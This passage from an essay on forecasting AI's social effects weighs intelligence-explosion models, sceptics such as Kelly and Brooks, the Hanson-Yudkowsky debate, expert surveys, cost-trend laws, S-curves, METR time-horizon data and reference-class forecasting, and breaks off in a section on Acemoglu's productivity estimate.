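*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) relies on a huge number of competent AI researchers instead of Good's single brilliant designer. It estimates that human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year, while the research effort AI systems could supply grows about 25-fold. This is because each year models of a given ability become about ten times cheaper to run, and companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power to run them on. If these trends last until AI matches the combined effort of human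 researchers, AI will far exceed it soon afterwards.

The paper then uses a formula from the economics of growth to work out what the extra effort would achieve:

growth rate of technology = α · S^0.75 · A^(−2.4)

S is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 is below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent −2.4 is negative because people find the easy ideas first.

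To fit a century of progress into a decade, technology has to advance ten times faster. Research effort must first jump about 21.5-fold, since 21.5^0.75 is about 10. It must then grow by 40 percent a year, or about 29-fold over the decade, to make up for ideas becoming harder to find. The total increase is about 620-fold. In the paper's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort, which would be more than enough.

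Unlike this calculation, Good's intelligence explosion requires AI to improve itself. Whether it happens depends on how much each round of research improves the next. Let r be the number of times software performance doubles when the total amount of research doubles. If AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to its own performance, each doubling of total research takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take 3.3 years when r = 1.5 and 75 years when r = 0.5.

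Data on several kinds of software suggest that r is generally above 1, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even. This is much better support than Good had. But the programmers who improved the software also had faster computers each year, so some of the improvement may have come from hardware rather than from their thinking.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

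AI already does some of the work of improving AI. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and test programs, had found a way to cut the training time of the company's Gemini models by 1 percent. On RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, the best models at the start of 2025 matched human experts who had up to about four hours for the same problems.

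The effect on people's work was less clear. In early 2025 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well. They took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them 20 percent faster. Those tools are now obsolete. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of their research, and agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

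It is harder to determine how much faster AI research as a whole now goes. Researchers also have to choose which ideas to test and wait for experiments to run, and the experiments use scarce computing power. A company that writes its code ten times faster may have ten times as many ideas waiting to be tested on the same computers. The share of code that AI writes is therefore weak evidence about r. A better test would be whether a company whose computing power stayed the same improved its models faster after AI took over more of the research.

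### Kelly's objections

In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, because each is good at different things. A squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do. He thinks AI will produce many new kinds of mind, each better than ours in some ways and worse in others.

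People do tend to imagine intelligence as a single scale, and Kelly is right that it has no agreed unit. But one system can be better than another without a common scale if it is at least as good at everything and better at something. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, calls his arguments unconvincing and describes it as almost certain that machine intelligence will eventually surpass ours. The modern argument also requires much less than superiority at everything. An AI that was bad at comforting a child could still start an intelligence explosion if it was good enough at AI research.

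Kelly answers that engineering always involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist. This argument has been a poor guide to language models. A single general model now translates, writes code and answers medical questions better than most earlier specialised programs.

Kelly also found no evidence that AI's abilities were growing exponentially by any measure, as opposed to the money and computing power going into them. At least one measure now shows such growth. METR found that the length of the software tasks the best models could complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person, had been doubling about every seven months. This measures one kind of work rather than intelligence, but Kelly had said that no measure showed exponential growth.

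His objection to "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress, has lasted better. Nobody can discover how cells age by reading everything published on the subject, because the necessary data don't exist yet, and collecting them requires waiting for cells to age. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a particle collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than reality only because they leave something out, and someone has to check them against reality.

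*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that some experiments can't go faster and gives several reasons why progress might speed up anyway. Mathematics and computer science need few physical experiments, and rapid progress there would raise the average pace even if medicine stood still. AI systems doing research could also spend the equivalent of millions of years planning the most informative experiments and analysing the results. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, has already predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, far more than laboratories could have determined by experiment.

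The average rate of progress across fields is a weak guide to how society will change, because a century of progress in mathematics would affect most people less than a century of progress in medicine. A footnote in the paper also covers the case where AI researchers run out of tasks that they can do at the same time. Progress would then depend on the logarithm of research effort, and ten million times more effort would make technology advance only about 13 times faster. That is still more than the tenfold speedup needed to fit a century of progress into a decade, but it leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. According to the paper, the case for a century in a decade is no longer clear once that difficulty is included.

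### Brooks's seven errors

Rodney Brooks, who has founded several robot companies, thinks forecasters go wrong in predictable ways. Brooks (2017) listed seven errors, later known as the "seven deadly sins" of AI prediction. One is overestimating a technology's effects in the short run and underestimating them in the long run, as Amara's law describes. Another is assuming that a machine that performs a task has the wider competence of a person who can do it. A third is forgetting how slowly people replace physical equipment.

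The other four bear more directly on the intelligence explosion:

- **Magic.** Isaac Newton could not have guessed the limits of an iPhone. He might have thought that it would run forever without charging, or that it could turn lead into gold. People who imagine a technology far beyond their own likewise have no idea what it can't do, and tend to assume it can do anything.
- **Suitcase words.** Marvin Minsky used this term for words such as "learn" that pack together many different abilities. A program that "learns" chess has only one of them.
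- **Exponentials.** The storage on a $400 iPod doubled every year from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. At that rate it would have passed 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256. Growth had stopped once people could carry all their music.
- **Hollywood scenarios.** In films a superintelligent machine arrives in a world that is otherwise unchanged. In reality people would already have lived with many weaker machines and adapted to them.

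Brooks is right that "you don't understand how powerful it will be" is not an argument. His point about exponentials also applies to the claim that AI research effort will keep growing 25-fold a year. But advocates can avoid both errors by giving a mechanism and a number, and people can measure r. The Hollywood objection assumes that change will be slow enough for people to adapt, which is what the two sides disagree about.

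### How the sceptics' predictions turned out

In 2017 Brooks described the limitations of AI accurately but greatly overestimated how long they would last. He wrote that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student who had been programming for a month, and he concluded that machines were a long way from writing AI systems better than people could. Nine years later, AI was writing most of the code at the companies that build it. He also observed that a program that could label a photo "people playing Frisbee in a park" could not say whether a person can eat a Frisbee. Ordinary chatbots can now do both.

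Brooks's dated predictions of January 2018 have done better. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he reviews those that were still open. He had predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. Waymo, the leading company, was in five major cities in 2025 and aimed to reach ten in 2026. He had also predicted that electric cars would not make up 30 percent of American car sales before 2027, and their share in 2025 was below 8.5 percent. He had not expected a robot that could find its way around almost any cluttered home, even in a laboratory, before 2026, and no one has shown one.

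Most of these predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. This format favors pessimists, because the prediction also comes true if the thing never happens. Brooks also grades his own predictions generously. He predicted that no American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo's passengers would probably say they have been using one for years, but Brooks does not count it because people in a control room sometimes tell the cars what to do.

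He had also predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) would appear between 2023 and 2027. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* he counts language models as fulfilling this prediction, though he admits he had no idea what the big thing would be. But language models are a form of deep learning, so on a strict reading they don't qualify.

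Sceptics have mostly been right about cars and robots in streets and homes, but wrong about software. An intelligence explosion would begin in software, so their record with physical machines is a poor reason to dismiss it, though it gives more reason to doubt that society would change as quickly as the software.

### Hanson against Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky both expected intelligent machines to transform the world, but disagreed about how to predict that change. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects arguments they began in 2008. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a sudden jump in one AI's abilities. He reasoned from how minds work that an AI able to redesign its own thinking might go from an obscure basement project to far beyond human ability in weeks or hours.

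In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson prefers to start from economic history. He looks for past events that suddenly and lastingly raised the world's growth rate, and finds three: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Each seems to have come mainly from better ways of sharing innovations, and each spread its gains more equally than the last. Dozens of other new factors had no such effect. If there were 50 factors in all, for example, the starting estimate for the chance that the next one raises growth this way would be 3 in 50, or 6 percent. Someone who expects self-improving AI to be an exception has to explain why, preferably with concepts economists have already tested on real growth.

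This method depends on choosing a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to serve as a guide. Yudkowsky complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps returning to its favourite comparison. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* gives the example of a critic who grouped the intelligence explosion with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had never come true. Hanson instead grouped it with the great changes in growth, all of which had happened.

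Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, had already argued that no past cases were similar enough to predict when AI would arrive, and that people tend to pick their analogies after deciding on the answer. In *Whence Your Abstractions?* he added that anyone who groups AI with farming and industry has already judged which causes matter. Hanson therefore can't entirely avoid theorising about minds. But his theories had at least been useful for explaining economies, while Yudkowsky's had no track record.

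*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review on the website LessWrong, checked the predictions each made in their debate. Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc, a project to enter millions of facts about the world by hand, which Hanson had considered promising. He was also right that AI would probably come before computer copies of human brains. Hanson was right that AI designs would become more alike and that an improvement to one would help others. He was also closer on computing power. Yudkowsky thought a mind as clever as a person's could probably run on a 2008 desktop computer, but AI progress since 2012 has relied on enormous increases in computing power.

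The reviewer searched about 700 pages for clear predictions, found the task painful, and gave Hanson a slight lead. Readers disagreed about several of the scores. Some argued that, as Yudkowsky had expected, developers usually train new models from scratch and one language model can't easily pass its knowledge to another. Others said Hanson's enthusiasm for Cyc suggested he would not have foreseen simple programs learning so much from text.

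Economic history better predicted how AI would spread, while reasoning about minds was more accurate about which kind of AI would work. Neither approach has yet settled the main question of what happens once AI does most AI research, because none of these predictions was about that. Hanson's three cases can supply a starting estimate, but only evidence about the mechanism, such as the value of r, can show how far to adjust it.

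### Disagreements about history

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society depend mainly on people's views of history rather than on technical facts. They divide the participants into "transformationalists" and "skeptics", who they say disagree on three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and what course technology follows over the long run.

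The clearest example of such an argument comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who accepts that each technology follows an S-curve and levels off. He argues that a new technology then takes over with a steeper curve, which keeps overall progress exponential, and he traces this pattern back to the Big Bang. No fact about today's computer chips could confirm or refute this. The idea is older than computers. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams inferred a "Law of Acceleration" from how quickly coal extraction was doubling, and he later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

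Fisher and Severini also distinguish people who consider the transformation inevitable from those who consider it likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for instance, made his claim conditional on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being possible. Fisher and Severini think the claim of inevitability requires much more proof. It can also be self-reinforcing, since a company that is certain someone will build superintelligence has a reason to build it first.

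They show how people argue, but do not measure how much of the disagreement each assumption explains. Some of the disagreement is certainly technical. Two people with the same view of history would still make different forecasts if one thought r was 0.5 and the other 1.5. Their account best fits the longest-range forecasts, which have the least evidence behind them. They conclude that debates about AI's future need experts from outside computer science. This is reasonable for questions about society, though historians have no better record of predicting technology.

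### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Experts have been no more consistent about dates. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. The predicted dates were often more than fifty years apart.

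Armstrong and Sotala attributed 62 of the 95 predictions to experts. Of these, 21 (34 percent) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 13 of the other 33 (39 percent). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Predicting AI in about twenty years is convenient for forecasters because it makes their work seem important now, with little risk of embarrassment before they retire. Armstrong and Sotala also tested Kevin Kelly's proposed rule that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

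They had expected experts to do badly at this task, because people become good at judgments by making many similar ones and quickly learning whether they were right, and nobody had ever seen human-level AI arrive. They also distinguished progress through steady work, which managers can estimate fairly well, from progress that needs a new insight. One of their examples of an insight nobody could schedule was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians obtained with AI's help in November 2026.

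The comparison between experts and others rested on a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts noticed that the published data had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than a model or an argument. An expert who built a model therefore counted as a non-expert, and a few people appeared in both groups. Sotala agreed that this had probably happened. When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by occupation, those working on general AI tended to expect it sooner than other AI researchers did.

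The correction removes the evidence that experts and non-experts gave the same answers, but it doesn't show that experts were accurate. The predicted dates are still widely spread, so most of them must be wrong. The similarity to past failed predictions was always weak evidence, because a prediction could only have failed by 2012 if its date was fairly close to when it was made.

### The same question in other words

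Surveys avoid the problem of choosing which predictions to collect, but the answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Grace and her colleagues have surveyed researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. They asked some when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others when "full automation of labour" would be possible, meaning that machines could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply.

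| Survey | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 (352 researchers) | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2023 (2,778 researchers) | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Researchers' forecast date for machines that can do every occupation should therefore be no later than their date for machines that can do every task, but it was 77 years later in 2016 and 69 years later in 2023. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both questions were about what would be possible. One likely reason is that researchers asked about occupations first had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Thinking about a surgeon's whole job may bring to mind difficulties that thinking about "every task" does not.

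The answers also changed quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast for when machines could do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the one for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. The 2023 forecasts predate the models of the past three years, so they are out of date. The gap between the two forecasts is still a reason to be wary of any survey that reports only one question, because a newspaper could have cited the same survey in 2023 to say that experts expected machines to match people in 24 years or in 93.

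### Why detailed stories persuade

A story about how AI will change society seems more likely when it includes the steps along the way, but each added step makes it less likely, because the probability that A and B both happen can't exceed the probability of A alone. Judging the more detailed story to be more likely is called the conjunction fallacy.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used the name "conjunction fallacy" for the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. They told students about a woman called Linda, who had been concerned about social justice when she was a student herself. About 85 percent thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Critics objected that some may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist. People also make the mistake less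 often when asked how many of 100 such women fit each description.

Professional forecasters made the same error even when each saw only one of the two options. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group at a forecasting conference how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The typical answer was 0.14 percent. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then break off relations. The typical answer was 0.47 percent. The invasion provided a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

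If an argument has five independent steps, each 80 percent likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 33 percent, as with the five links from invention to social effect. A reader who finds every step convincing will probably expect a much higher figure. But dividing an event into steps can also make it look too unlikely. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. He gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each stage, or about 2 percent overall, but Trump won the nomination.

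Steps are often correlated, because whatever makes one succeed helps with the next. Suppose conditions are equally likely to be good or bad, and each of five steps has a 95 percent chance of success in good conditions and a 65 percent chance in bad ones. Each step has an 80 percent chance overall, and the chance that all five succeed is 44 percent. Treating the steps as independent would give 33 percent. A forecaster can allow for this by estimating each step's chance assuming the earlier ones have already happened. Silver should have given the later stages better odds, since a candidate who survives the early ones is stronger than he first appeared.

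There may also be several routes to the same outcome. If three independent routes each have a 33 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70 percent (1 − 0.67³ ≈ 0.70). The total is lower if the routes tend to succeed or fail together. For example, if all three depend on a condition with a 50 percent chance, and each has a 66 percent chance once it holds, the total is only 48 percent.

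*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes fast progress both with and without a software feedback loop, so doubts about the loop alone don't refute its argument. But both routes require AI to match human researchers first, and both can stall while people wait for experiments.

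## Methods that use data: trends, past cases and economic models

Forecasters who distrust detailed stories can start from data about the past. They can extend a trend, count how similar cases turned out, or put measured quantities into an economic model. Extending trends is the best tested of these methods, but it mostly predicts costs and capabilities, so forecasters of social effects have to rely on past cases and economic models.

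### Costs that fall with experience

Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, reported in 1936 that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by roughly the same percentage each time total output doubled. Wright's law applies this to other products:

cost = a · x^(−b)

Here x is the number of units ever made, a is the cost of the first one, and b sets how quickly the cost falls. If each doubling makes a product 20 percent cheaper, b is about 0.32, and after three doublings the product costs about 51 percent of what it did at first (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). To use the law, a forecaster plots past costs against past output on logarithmic scales, fits a straight line and extends it.

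The forecaster also has to predict output. If cumulative output grows by 25 percent a year, it doubles about every three years, and the cost falls by about 7 percent a year. A generalised version of Moore's law skips this step by assuming that the cost falls by a constant percentage each year. As long as output grows steadily, the two laws give the same forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that when one law's forecast for a technology is badly wrong, the other's usually is too, and in the same direction.

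The laws have different implications for what a government can achieve. Under Wright's law, a subsidy that speeds up production also makes the product cheaper sooner, but under Moore's law it doesn't, because the cost depends only on the date. It is hard to tell from past data which law is right, because cheaper products also sell better, so falling costs may have caused some of the growth in output.

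### An error band for solar panels

A cost trend is much more useful with an estimate of how wrong it may be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, estimated this error using data on 53 technologies, including transistors, polyester and Japanese beer. They picked a past date, took the six years of costs up to then, extended the average yearly change by up to 20 years and compared the result with the actual costs. They did this more than 6,000 times.

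In their model, a technology's cost (in logarithms) changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock. The shocks don't fade, so a lucky year leaves the cost lower for good and errors build up over time. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m past yearly changes, the variance of the error is

K²(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term comes from shocks still to come. The second arises because the forecaster has only estimated the trend, and a small error in its slope grows with distance. The squared errors in the real data were about twice as large as this, because good years tend to follow good years, so Farmer and Lafond added a correction.

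They applied the method to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Over 33 years of data, the logarithm of the price had been falling by 0.10 a year, with a K of 0.15. The middle forecast for 2030 is therefore 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about $0.15. The corrected formula gives a standard deviation of 1.03 for the logarithm of the price. The range within two standard deviations of the middle forecast, which should cover about 95 percent of outcomes, runs from $0.02 to $1.18. Without the correction, it would run from $0.03 to $0.69. By 2024, Chinese factories were selling panels for around $0.10 per watt, already below the middle forecast for 2030 but well inside the corrected range.

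A range that wide can still help with a decision. For example, if a rival source of power cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and its price never changed, the formula would give solar a 72 percent chance of being cheaper in 2030.

The test made trends look more reliable than they are in practice, because Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies for showing no significant improvement. One of these was nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen steeply. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known to leave it out. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress was also somewhat slower than the trends implied, though there were few data at that range.

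Trends can also break. Between 1993 and 2004, the clock speed of Intel's fastest desktop processors rose from 66 megahertz to 3.8 gigahertz, doubling about every two years. At that pace they would have reached 1,000 gigahertz by about 2020, but faster chips overheated, and the fastest now run at around 6 gigahertz. The number of transistors on a chip kept rising, so forecasters who extended that trend did far better. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) advises forecasters to ask what is driving a trend before extending it, though in 1999 few people were asking whether heat would limit clock speeds.

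### Trend models against experts

In 2021 Jing Meng and colleagues compared cost trends with expert opinion. They collected experts' forecasts of what six energy technologies would cost in 2019, and produced their own using models based on Wright's and Moore's laws and only earlier data. Each forecast came with a range that should have contained the true cost nine times out of ten. The models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' did, and the models' middle forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. Both methods underestimated how fast most of the costs would fall.

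This is a small test, covering only six technologies in a single year. The six results are also not fully independent, because government support for clean energy pushed several of the costs down together. Still, the experts' ranges were too narrow, the same fault that undermined Kahn and Wiener's forecasts for 2000.

Trend models need a record of past costs, which a technology like fusion power doesn't have. They also can't incorporate news, such as a ban parliament passed last week. Farmer and Lafond recommend using both methods side by side.

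### S-curves and the unknown ceiling

No quantity can grow exponentially forever, so forecasters often fit an S-curve. The most common is the logistic curve:

f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate and t₀ is the midpoint, when the curve reaches half its ceiling. A forecaster fits the three numbers to past data and uses the fitted curve to predict when growth will slow and at what level it will stop.

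Forecasters can learn almost nothing about the ceiling from early data. The table compares two curves with the same growth rate, 0.5 a year. One has a ceiling of 100 and a midpoint at year 20, the other a ceiling of 1,000 and a midpoint at year 24.6.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 15 | 7.6 | 8.2 |
| 20 | 50 | 91 |
| 30 | 99 | 937 |

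Long before the midpoint t₀, the formula is very close to L · e^(−kt₀) · e^(kt). Data from this period therefore determine k and the product L · e^(−kt₀), but not the ceiling L itself. A ceiling ten times higher with a midpoint 4.6 years later gives the same product. Even in year 15, the two curves differ by only 8 percent, which measurement error could easily hide.

In 1994, Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis fitted about 35,000 simulated S-curves to measure how much data a forecaster needs. If the data covered at least half of the rise and each point was accurate to within 10 percent, the estimated ceiling was usually within 20 percent of the true one. This is the best case, since they knew their data came from a logistic curve. By the halfway point, much of what a forecaster wanted to predict has already happened.

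Forecasters can do better when they already know the upper limit of growth. In 1971 John Fisher and Robert Pry modelled how a new product replaces an old one, using the new product's market share, which can't exceed 100 percent. In their model, the ratio s/(1 − s), where s is the share, grows by a constant percentage each year, so the share takes as long to rise from 50 to 90 percent as from 10 to 50. But a product's share may stop growing well below 100 percent. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity rose quickly in the 1970s and 1980s, peaked at about 17 percent in the mid-1990s and then fell.

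### How long a task AI can finish

The trend that AI forecasters cite most comes from METR, the evaluation group that ran the trial of experienced programmers. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group first measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has an AI model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people need. The task length at which the model has a 50 percent chance of success is its "time horizon". This is a measure of task difficulty, and the model usually finishes much faster than a person would.

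In March 2025, METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. After changing its set of tasks in January 2026, METR (2026) cut its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, but its estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed near 196 days. The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), came out in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months.

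The forecast depends heavily on which part of the record one extends. At the end of 2025 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Doubling every seven months would raise it to 16 hours in a year, while doubling every 3.6 months would raise it to 50. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that in January she publicly forecast 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. By early March a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and she concluded that she had been much too cautious. The horizon of a working week reported in November is close to the top of her range, although METR had changed its test by then by adding longer tasks.

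The estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and the model could do most of them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

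The same proportional increase in task length can also add more difficulty for AI at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in the time horizon may have come from this range, where longer tasks are barely harder.

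METR doesn't fit an S-curve because it has seen no slowdown and because small changes in the data would give "wildly different asymptotes". These are good reasons not to estimate a ceiling, but they aren't evidence that no ceiling exists.

### Why longer tasks don't translate into jobs

A time horizon belongs to the second of the five links from invention to social effect, which is how good a technology will become and when. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do everyone's job. The people it timed were new to each task, so they worked more slowly than an employee who knew the project. Most of the tasks were in software, with clear instructions and answers a computer could check, whereas most jobs involve other people and have vaguer goals.

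The November update added tasks that call for judgement, and the models did poorly on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own office work. None of them, including the two that lead its index of capabilities, met the standard it sets for an employee.

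Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' use of AI. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because Naam inferred the extrapolated horizons from a separate index of AI capability and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. But the gap is too large to blame on measurement error alone, and its direction is what one would expect from METR's own warnings.

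A more direct approach is to measure how much better models help the people who use them. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them an older or a newer model. Those with the newer model, Claude Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older one achieved in eight, which made them about 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single task that suits AI well, but repeating the trial with each new model would give forecasters a trend in usefulness, which is closer to what they want to know.

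Planners can still use capability trends to decide when to reconsider. Sarma and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on signs that would undermine a long timeline, such as AI completing several-week software projects without help. On METR's latest figures, the length of tasks AI can complete would have to double only once or twice more to reach that point, at least for well-defined projects and a 50 percent success rate.

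### The inside and the outside view

In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman was part of a team in Israel writing a school textbook and course on decision-making. Each member estimated how long the work would still take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked a colleague who knew the field how similar teams had done. The colleague said that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years, although he had just given an estimate in line with everyone else's. The team finished eight years later.

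In 1993, Kahneman and Dan Lovallo called the team's first approach the "inside view", in which forecasters start from the plan and imagine how the work will go. Forecasters who take the "outside view" ignore the details and look at how similar projects turned out. People naturally take the inside view, which tends to be too optimistic because a plan leaves out most of the ways things can go wrong.

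The Danish planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, finds out how far they missed their estimates, and adjusts the new estimate accordingly. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues had collected the costs of 258 transport projects, nearly nine in ten of which went over budget. On average, railways cost 45 percent more than planned, bridges and tunnels 34 percent, and roads 20 percent.

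In 2004, Flyvbjerg converted these records into standard budget additions for the British government. A railway planner willing to accept a 50 percent risk of overspending should add 40 percent, and one who will accept only a 20 percent risk should add 57 percent. Reviewers soon applied these figures to a planned tram line in Edinburgh, raising its estimate from £255 million to £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80 percent chance. The tram that opened in 2014, on a partly different route, cost £776 million. A single case can't refute a probability, but even the estimates adjusted with the base rate were far too low.

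Flyvbjerg's team also studied how many people used the new railways and roads, which is closer to a social effect. Passenger forecasts for railways were too high in nine out of ten cases, by an average of 106 percent, so about half the expected passengers turned up. Traffic forecasts for roads showed no such bias, but half were wrong by more than 20 percent. Planners who wanted their railway approved had a reason to overestimate its passengers, so some of the railway errors were probably deliberate.

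Forecasters can use past cases even when there are too few for statistical analysis. The National Research Council describes a procedure that Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong devised. Experts list similar cases, rate how similar each one is, and record how it ended. Someone else then derives the forecast by a fixed rule, such as taking the outcome of the most similar case. In Green and Armstrong's 2007 test on eight conflicts, experts using the procedure predicted the outcome correctly 46 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for experts using unaided judgement.

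### A new technology fits several classes

Flyvbjerg could compare a railway with other railways, but AI could belong to several classes of past cases, each with a different record. As a general-purpose technology, it resembles electricity, which took about forty years to change factories. As software, it resembles the smartphone, which spread to most people in rich countries within a decade. The cases of bank tellers and radiologists suggest that a labour-saving tool may leave employment stable for years. Hanson's class of great changes in economic growth has only three cases that count as successes.

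Narrowing the class makes the cases more similar but leaves fewer of them. If one case in a class of ten had the outcome, the base rate is 10 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. With 25 cases out of 250, the base rate is the same, but the plausible range is only about 7 to 14 percent. A forecaster who wants this precision has to include cases that resemble AI much less.

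One response is to weight the classes by how likely AI is to behave like each. Suppose electricity-like technologies have a 10 percent chance of transforming an industry within ten years and software-like ones have a 60 percent chance. A forecaster who thinks AI is equally likely to behave like either should say 35 percent, and one who gives the software class a weight of 80 percent should say 50 percent. The 10 and 60 percent figures come from past cases, but forecasters must use judgement to choose the weights, and people who disagree about AI will choose different ones.

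Past cases help more with narrow questions, such as how fast hospitals will adopt an AI system. Hospitals have bought expensive new equipment many times, and insurers have often had to decide whether to pay for it, so a forecast can use that record. Past cases help less with AI as a whole, because nobody knows which class of past technologies it belongs to.

### Acemoglu's calculation

Daron Acemoglu's low estimate of AI's economic effect comes from an unusually simple model. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he relied on a result by the economist Charles Hulten. If a technology makes some tasks cheaper, the economy's total-factor productivity rises by approximately

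share of tasks affected (by value) × average cost saving on those tasks

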